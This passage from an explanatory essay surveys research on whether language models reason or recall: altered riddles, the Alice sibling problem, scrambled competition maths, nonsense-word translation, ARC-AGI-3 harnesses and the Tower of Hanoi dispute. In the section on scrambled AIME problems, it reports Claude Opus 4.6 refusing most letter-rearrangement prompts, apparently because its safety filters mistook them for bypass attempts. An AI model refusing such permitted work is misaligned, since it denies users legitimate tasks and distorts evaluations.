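A bigger difference is what the two groups knew. The researchers left out responses from people who already knew the riddle, which were only 8 of 600. So the human figures describe people seeing the riddles for the first time, while the models had seen many of them before. People who know the original may well make the same mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even if they know it was Noah.

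The most serious limitation is that no model ran in thinking mode, where it reasons in writing before answering. The only working the models wrote was a one-sentence explanation, so the results show their more or less immediate answers. Many people who knew the riddle would also say "the horse" at first, then correct themselves. Written reasoning would probably help, though it fell far short of fixing the problem when Liu and colleagues changed a number in school maths problems.

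Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had this help anyway. Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the responses used thinking mode, but they mention switching it off only for Qwen3.5 and otherwise left the models on their default settings. If Gemini reasons by default without showing it, that could explain its lead. But Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done the same, and it got only 47.0%.

### The same sum with different numbers

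Researchers were altering familiar tasks well before this. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Yoon Kim and colleagues changed the rules of tasks that models were good at, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 5 + 4 is written 10. The models of the time still got some right but did much worse than in base 10. A year later *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned a popular set of school maths problems into templates for generating versions with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell somewhat with new numbers and more when the problem included an irrelevant detail.

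These results were influential, but in both cases the change may have made the task harder. Base 9 is harder for people too, and an irrelevant detail is one more thing the reader has to discard. The drop from changing only the numbers was also modest for the better models. A cleaner experiment would change something that doesn't affect the difficulty and find an effect too large to be chance.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, come close to this with a very simple problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister as well:

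answer = M + 1, where M is the number of sisters Alice has.

They used four versions:

| Version | Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Versions 2 and 3 also mention the sisters before the brothers, which shouldn't affect the answer either. The researchers asked each model every version at least 30 times, and GPT-4 60 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on version 4 and hardly ever on version 3. With 60 tries, a model with a 50% chance of success would usually score between about 37% and 63%, so chance doesn't explain this difference. The difference remained when the researchers told the model to think carefully and double-check its work.

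Most of the models did badly on every version. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most others scored below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

To rule out that the models were bad at family relationships or at reading the numbers, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed only the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem, M + 1, and answering it also requires counting Alice as a girl. Models that had failed the original almost completely did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared.

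So the models could do each part of the problem, but they couldn't reliably look at the family from the brother's position and count Alice among his sisters. That step is slightly harder, and a tired person might well answer 6 instead of 7. Nezhurina and colleagues are surely right that adults solve the problem easily, but they don't compare error rates. The extra difficulty could explain a low average, but not why GPT-4 nearly always succeeded with one sister and four brothers and nearly always failed with four sisters and one brother.

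Stored answers don't explain that difference well either, unless version 4 happened to be in GPT-4's training text. A general procedure for the problem would add one every time, whatever the numbers. Approximate retrieval fits best, because accuracy would then depend on how closely each version resembles something in the training data. But nobody has checked GPT-4's training data for near matches, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

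### What happens once the problem is public

The family problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, got nearly every version right and still did well when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy collapsed when Nezhurina and colleagues tried a variant they had not yet published, in which Bob is Alice's brother. The variant says that Alice has 3 sisters and Bob has 6 brothers, then asks how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, because the sibling named in the question must again be counted too.

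They suspected that the original problem was in Claude's training data. To see what effect that would have, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples generated from the original template. Before this training, it hardly ever solved the problem. Afterwards, it was right almost every time on most versions. It also solved the version with Bob in place of Alice but, like Claude, failed on the one with both of them.

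The experiment shows that training on the problem would be enough to produce Claude's results. It doesn't show that Claude was trained on it, and a few weeks is not much time for a new problem to get into the training of a model about to be released. The small Llama model had learnt more than a list of answers, since it could handle a change of name, but it had not learnt the general rule about siblings, so the experiment deliberately produced a small example of approximate retrieval.

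Reasoning models did better, but many had the same weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a version about friends, to avoid problems that might have leaked into training data. Alice has some male and some female friends, and they are all friends with one another and with nobody else. The model has to say how many female friends one of the men has. Ruling out other friends also removes a possible ambiguity in the family version, where a brother might have half-sisters whom Alice doesn't share.

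DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from January 2025, averaged 59% on this problem, though its scores varied widely between versions. The same model scores 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition-style problems. The gap was widest for a smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning, which scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on Alice's friends. Another model of the same size, built from the same family of base models, got 70% on Alice's friends. A score as low as 0.3% looks like the result of repeating one mistake, such as leaving out Alice, rather than guessing.

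OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did well, averaging over 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied little between versions. But on a longer puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored under 60% on one version and over 80% on another that differed by a single number. For closed models like these, we can't rule out that similar problems were in the training data.

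This evidence suggests that high scores on hard problems don't guarantee a reliable method for easy ones. But the set of problems is narrow, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that GPT-4o handled problems of the *GSM-Symbolic* kind well, so the weakness doesn't appear every time someone changes the numbers in a sum. The newest leading models they tested date from January 2025, so it would be a mistake to assume that Fable 5.2 still leaves Alice out of the count.

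### Removing the right answer

Testers can also alter a multiple-choice question by leaving the question itself unchanged and replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that picks the option it associates most strongly with the question should get this version wrong, because the option it would have picked is gone.

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) applied this change to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark that ranges from school to professional level, and to 950 questions for university entrance in Spain that had never been public. Their later account, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), covers 16 models, whose accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%.

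| Model | Original MMLU questions, English | With "None of the other answers" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% it would get by choosing at random among four options, so it must be avoiding the new option, not just failing to work out the answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learnt from exam papers that "none of the others" is usually wrong. This learnt association misleads the model, much as riddle-like wording led other models to answer as if there were a trick, and it fits approximate retrieval well.

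The results are weaker evidence against general reasoning than the researchers suggest. A model can still rely mostly on memory to answer the altered questions, although the researchers argue that pure memorisation isn't enough because the right option no longer has any connection with the question. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". Anyone who remembers that the capital is Canberra can see that it's missing. The model must compare what it remembers with the list and rely on the result, which is a useful skill but still depends on memory.

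The altered questions are also harder for a reason unrelated to training data. The model could answer the original questions by picking the best of four options, but now it has to rule out three, including any that is partly right. People would presumably find this harder too, but Sánchez Salido and colleagues leave a comparison with people to future work. They also didn't ask the models to reason step by step, though o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, as reasoning models, do so anyway.

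The private questions were included to separate memory from difficulty. If models were relying on answers they had seen, removing the right option should lower accuracy more on the public benchmark. It did, but not by much. Accuracy fell by an average of about 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. Since accuracy fell by half even on questions that had never been public, memorized answers to specific questions can explain only a small part of the effect.

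In the 2025 version of the study, average scores fell slightly more on translated questions than on questions in their original language. On MMLU, which was written in English, the drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. That version nevertheless claimed the opposite pattern, which would be expected if the models had memorised the originals. The 2026 account more carefully describes the differences between languages as minimal.

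Percentage drops can mislead as well. Llama 2 7B had one of the smallest drops on MMLU, but only because it got so few questions right to begin with. Sánchez Salido and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1-70B the most robust model because it lost least, though o3-mini answered more of the altered questions correctly. Both are reasoning models, and the newer models in the sample generally lost less than the older ones. No model in the sample is more recent than early 2025, so if this trend has continued, current models should do considerably better.

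### Competition problems in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on problems whose text is disrupted but whose meaning is unchanged. It takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and transforms them in 13 ways. Some changes are mild, such as inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word, or interleave two problems letter by letter. Another arranges the text in a grid, running left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on.

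Nearly every prompt explained how to undo the change, and the "not not" versions needed no explanation. The right answer stays the same, so this is a kind of paraphrase test, though it changes the text far more than rewording a sentence does. Unlike the models in the riddle experiment, these had thinking modes switched on where available.

GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. GPT-5.4's loss may be partly noise, since the competition has only 30 problems a year and the model had eight attempts at each. Open models did much worse, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B 47%. On some of the changes, Qwen3 got nothing right.

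Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging letters, and Golikov and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. So the figure is not evidence of how well Claude reasons. If they had published only the average, Claude would have looked about as fragile as a 7-billion-parameter model.

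The open models' failures don't necessarily show that they had memorised the standard versions either. Splitting a word into separate letters removes its familiar tokens, and the model has to rebuild them before it can start on the maths. Text that runs down columns is harder still. On the 2024 problems, Gemini got 99% right when the text snaked along rows and 65% when it snaked up and down columns. A person would probably find the columns more tiresome too, but the difference would be smaller. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for anyone with pen and paper, though they report no trial with people.

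Some models also reached the experiment's limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt. On one of the grid tasks, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of about 27,000 tokens and got no answers right. Golikov and colleagues describe these attempts as unproductive loops, so a higher limit might not have helped much.

In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the problems unchanged but put several in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models did worse on that problem than when it came alone. Its wording was the same, so lost familiarity can't be the cause. The researchers attribute the drop to interference from the model's work on the earlier problems. Accuracy may therefore fall after a change of presentation for reasons unrelated to memory.

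The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are harder to explain if models only repeat or recombine familiar text. No website is likely to contain an AIME problem interleaved letter by letter with another one. To answer it, a model has to follow the instructions and recover the problem without losing its place. These two models mostly managed that on a wide range of transformations, so they seem to have been applying a general procedure, at least for the decoding.

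What they did after decoding is less certain. The 2024 and 2025 problems and their solutions were public long before the test, so a model that recovered the original text could in principle have remembered the answer. A model that decoded the problem by a general procedure and then recalled the solution would show the same small drop in score when the text was scrambled.

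## Problems whose answers could not have been stored

Testers can rule out recall by asking for an answer that did not exist when the model's training ended. One way is to disguise a text so thoroughly that no stored copy would match it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with random nonsense and asked chat models to translate the result. In one passage, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model translated as "He dragged a spare chair".

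### Sentences made of nonsense words

*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) describes the procedure in full. A program replaces the stem of each content word with an invented string that looks like English, and puts back endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". It leaves the word order, punctuation, numerals and small grammatical words alone. A sentence about a boy who goes into a shop for gum becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Within a passage, each nonsense word always stands for the same original word, but the pairing is random, so the invented stem gives no clue to the original word's meaning.

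On its own, the sentence could be about a toasted bagel or a used book. But earlier in the passage, a woman has "ghunged up" a zawk and "thwuiffed down", and someone who pulls something up and then sits down has usually pulled up a chair. The clue is easy to follow once you know the answer, but the model had to find it while the other content words were nonsense too.

Some of the translations depend on memory. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave models the first stanza of Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky* with new nonsense words, the models matched it to the original, even when BLANK replaced nearly all the content words. The small words and their order were enough to identify a memorized text.

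The researchers therefore also used texts that were certainly new, including an ESPN report on an American football trade, which they tested on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards and that a team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million. The numerals, which the procedure leaves in place, must have helped. The model also named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". Given a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, OpenAI's o3 guessed that the writer was asking about the flavouring MSG in the United States. Once the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 guessed a Dutch smoked beef and got most of the rest right.

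Lupyan and Yang measured the ability with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They converted each translation and its original into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average score was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. Any two podcast transcripts resemble each other somewhat, so the researchers also compared each translation with a random passage of the same genre, which gave 0.43. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but individual scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. The measure is unreliable in the middle of that range, because a translation that captures the gist can score the same as one that gets only some details right.

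The 0.99 score was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, and the model recovered texts perfectly only when they were in its training data. To test how much familiarity mattered in general, Lupyan and Yang paired nine passages from sources in the training data with nine from unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar passages scored 0.69 and the new ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. With only nine pairs, though, the test could easily have missed a real advantage for familiar passages.

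One student essay scored 0.92, well above the 0.54 for a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic. The essay describes a film whose hero is Chow Mo-wan, and the translation calls him Chow. Grammar alone could not have turned "Wourge Phrear-gwurr" into that name. The model must have recognised the plot of Wong Kar-wai's *In the Mood for Love*, which many web pages summarise. Although the essay was new to the model, its story was familiar, so the test controlled for familiar wording but not for familiar subjects.

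Still, a store of phrases could not produce these translations. A search for the exact words would find nothing, since nobody had written "ghanc zawk" before. A search that ignored the nonsense and looked for "He", a past-tense verb, "a" and two more words would find a vast number of sentences, with no basis for choosing among them. The pattern of a whole passage is distinctive, but only the original would match it exactly, and if the text is new, the original is not in the store.

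Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas nevertheless call the ability pattern matching. They rely on construction grammar, a theory that treats a language as a large collection of patterns, from fixed idioms to partly filled phrases such as "jog someone's memory" to bare templates such as subject, verb and object. Each pattern in a nonsense passage leaves many readings open, but the readings have to fit together, and few combinations do. The researchers compare this to making out a blurred word from the words around it, and think much of human thought works the same way. For example, most adults can define an even number, yet some misjudge 798 as odd.

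If pattern matching includes all this, then we learn little about a model's limits by calling it a pattern matcher. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval could also fit the results, but only if "close to the training examples" can include similarity in abstract structure as well as wording. Lupyan and Yang also found that only reasoning models succeeded at the task. Chat models without a chain of thought did it badly, and models trained only to continue text could not do it at all. This complicates both accounts. Perhaps the written steps let a model try out a reading and drop it when it conflicts with another sentence, but the researchers admit they have only a vague idea of the mechanism.

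Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried something like the reverse in their preprint *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and asked models to follow them without seeing any example output. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so habits learnt from ordinary text would often lead to wrong answers. Five model set-ups, including GPT-4o and an Ai2 OLMo model, each produced 50 outputs per rule. For every rule, at least one of them clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. They conclude that surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, can't explain this behaviour. That seems right, but few sceptics would now defend the extreme view that this rules out. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction occurs under some conditions.

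### Games without instructions

With language tests, it is hard to be sure what the training text contained. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games that avoid language altogether. Each game, or environment, shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nobody explains the rules or even the aim. The player can discover how the game works on an easy first level, and must combine lessons from earlier levels to complete later ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

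The designers also had to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the foundation deliberately made these different from the 25 public ones.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs to complete a level:

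level score = (moves by a typical successful person ÷ moves by the model)²

A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total is an average over all the games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

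When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one of the private sets with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models: it also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra's scores varied with the amount of reasoning it could do before each move:

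| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered.

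OpenAI had complained about this sort of problem in July. The harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, compares scores from the two harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

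I think the Standard harness is better for comparing models and the Provider Adapter is better for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter supplies memory and no hints about the games, while some other harnesses do more. Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, but stayed at 0.0% on another, so the improvement came from strategies that suited particular games. Astra's improvement covered nearly the whole private set.

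With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On the Standard harness, it wrote notes in an improvised shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. That example comes from a public game, so Astra might have encountered the game in training. For the private games, it presumably had to work out its plans from what happened on the grid.

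Training on similar games is a more serious worry. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. For example, Gemini 3 correctly matched the code numbers in one of those puzzles to their colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. OpenAI could have generated similar games to train Astra, and outsiders can't check whether it did. Astra would not have learnt the answers to the private games this way, but it might have learnt well-rehearsed ways of exploring them. A method that works on new games of this type is a general procedure, even if the model learnt it from thousands of others, but we couldn't expect it to work on a different type of problem. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

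### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new puzzle using a rule that the puzzle's designers did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such shortcuts in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with a code from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to give both their rule and the answer.

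In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: find the least common values, sort them by code number and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, and someone who saw only the colours could not have used it.

When o3 was given the puzzles as grids of numbers and could use programming tools, it solved 75.6% of them, slightly more than the 73% that people had solved in an earlier study. About 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure could be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human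 figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with grids of numbers.

A model might not have used the rule it stated, but its answer matched that rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. When they gave the models pictures, accuracy dropped sharply and the pattern reversed. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. A score can therefore underestimate what a model has grasped as well as overestimate it.

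These shortcuts are closer to reasoning than to recalling stored answers, since Claude apparently worked out its odd rule from the examples in front of it. But they undermine the assumption that a model with the right answer has grasped the concept and would apply it elsewhere. ConceptARC is especially vulnerable to shortcuts because a lucky rule only has to work for one more grid. In ARC-AGI-3, a lucky rule would probably fail within a level or two, since each game has several mechanics and at least six levels. That makes Astra's result harder to explain by shortcuts, though Beger and colleagues tested only models from 2025.

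### Open problems in mathematics

Even the person who poses an open problem in mathematics doesn't know the answer. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points on a flat surface. Three points can form a triangle with three such pairs, and four points allow at most five. The hard part of this problem, known as the unit distance problem, is finding how fast the maximum grows as n increases. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it "in one shot", as Quanta Magazine puts it.

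It is hard to believe that a problem so famous already had a solution in some obscure paper, though other problems on lists of open problems may. The evidence from earlier successes is more mixed. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems, and the rediscovered solutions may well have been in the system's training text.

Quanta Magazine treats the unit distance proof as correct but does not say who checked it. It reports that nobody disputes that reasoning models can produce significant and accurate results. The only source for the claim that the model worked without proof-checking software is OpenAI's Bubeck. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering a network with loops so that each link belongs to exactly two of them. Its post about the ARC-AGI-3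 settings mentions this in passing and does not discuss how anyone verified the proof. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't depend on OpenAI's word, because ARC Prize ran Astra's games itself and kept them private.

Even a correct proof leaves open how reliably the model reasons. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless proof is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one flawless proof is

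1 − (1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 95%.

Software can then find the good proof among hundreds of bad ones. Lean, for example, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on it. A success of this kind would be better evidence about the whole system than about any single chain of thought. If OpenAI's model found its proof alone and in one attempt, its individual steps must have been far more reliable than 95%. Quanta Magazine's phrase suggests that it did, but leaves open how many runs OpenAI made and how many other problems it tried first.

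A test on a fixed set of open problems would show failures as well as successes. Suppose a model tried 50 of them on a fixed budget and solved two. The low rate would be weak evidence against general reasoning, because human mathematicians had not solved the problems either. But two successes wouldn't show that the model had a reliable method, and those two problems might be the ones that known techniques already came closest to solving.

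A new result may consist entirely of known methods in a new combination. Most human proofs also combine known methods, so recombination alone can't distinguish retrieval from reasoning. The model's ability to tell whether a method still works in its new setting matters more. The models that gave trick answers to altered riddles failed at this, but a valid proof of an open problem requires it at every step.

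Kambhampati accepts that the mathematical results are real. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine about the unit distance proof. In his view, though, reasoning models contain "no extra magic" beyond more specific training. Mathematics and programming suit that training because developers can automatically reward a valid proof or a program that runs. After enough of this, he thinks, a model can piece together a plausible solution from examples of what the steps look like, without learning a general procedure, and people or software can then check the result. *ARC-AGI-3* argued similarly in the spring that reasoning models do well where they have both broad knowledge of a field and exact feedback.

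Kambhampati's account explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and code, and why a model can excel there but be unreliable elsewhere. It is less convincing about a long proof that a model finds without a checker, because a proof built from steps that only look right would soon go wrong. If retrieval can get every step right in an argument that nobody has made before, it does most of what people mean by reasoning. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain away their successes.

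He has a point about mathematics, since a proof that passes checking is correct however the model arrived at it. Mitchell answers that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a system in other fields too. A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice usually has no checker like Lean to catch a step that only looks right.

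## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and what written reasoning shows

In 2025, the Tower of Hanoi became the centre of an argument about whether reasoning models really reason. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs on the left-hand peg and the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the right-hand peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. These rules are so exact that software can check every step of an answer as well as the result.

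With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. The small disc goes to the right-hand peg, the medium disc to the middle, and the small disc on top of the medium one. The large disc then moves to the right. The small disc goes back to the left, the medium disc goes onto the large one, and the small disc goes on top.

The same idea works for any number of discs. To move n discs, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, then move the other n − 1 on top of it. The procedure is recursive, which means that it uses itself: moving n − 1 discs is the same puzzle with one disc fewer. So each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one:

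moves for n discs = 2 × (moves for n − 1 discs) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 20 discs need over a million, but the individual moves don't get any harder. A simple rule solves the puzzle without any planning. On every other turn, the solver moves the smallest disc, always in the same direction around the pegs. In between, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. The direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. Anyone who can follow this rule can solve a tower of any height, given enough patience.

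### The collapse in accuracy

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World, a river crossing, and a checkers puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a single line have to change places. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules.

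"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1. Each model had 25 tries at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The Tower of Hanoi prompt included the three-disc solution as an example. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the discs ended up in the right place, even if a shorter solution existed.

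On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of towers with eight discs but practically none with nine. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but started writing less as they neared the size at which they failed, even though they were far below their output limit.

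In another trial, Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of discs. This is the most troubling result in the paper, because a system that can apply general procedures should do better when given one. But the recursive algorithm is awkward to follow by hand. With eight discs, you have to keep track of your place at up to eight levels, each for a smaller tower than the one before. The rule about the smallest disc would have been a fairer test, since it only requires you to know the current position and whether the smallest disc moves next.

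Performance also didn't depend simply on the number of moves. Claude solved nearly every five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three actors and their agents, which takes 11. It usually went wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect it failed because the web contains few examples of larger river-crossing puzzles, which would fit Kambhampati's account. This is a guess, because they had no access to the training data.

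### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which argued that the failures came from the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that the answers were too long for the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and a list for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped towers of more than 12 discs. But the models were already failing at eight or nine discs, where the list takes only 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early even though they had room to continue. One model did write that "the pattern continues" and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

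A model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves. The Apple researchers instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, and gave it ten tries at each height. It still failed consistently at about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth without breaking any rules. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the tallest towers but not the failures at eight discs.

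Lawsen's objection to the river crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross without breaking the rules, yet the original experiment included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models were already mostly failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

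Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is long but simple because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 trips, and everyone is always with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. It could evidently manage a long answer when each step was much like the last.

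Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were right, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas the list of 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. Lawsen made too few attempts to give reliable percentages, but nobody seems to doubt the result. Shojaee and colleagues object that the program is a standard exercise, which probably appears many times in the models' training data, and that letting a computer make the moves doesn't test whether the model can make them itself.

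They are right about that, but Lawsen's result also weakens their trial with the supplied algorithm. If the models had already learned the algorithm, supplying it would help little. In response, the Apple team repeated the trial with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is to try each possible move and backtrack when stuck, so the model still has to search, which is much more than carrying out a list of steps.

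### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, think the dispute comes from confusing planning, or deciding what steps to take, with execution, or carrying them out. Small errors add up over a long task, as they do in a long proof. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps is p^t, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

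ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. Occasional errors alone could therefore explain a sudden drop in success between seven discs (127 moves) and nine (511).

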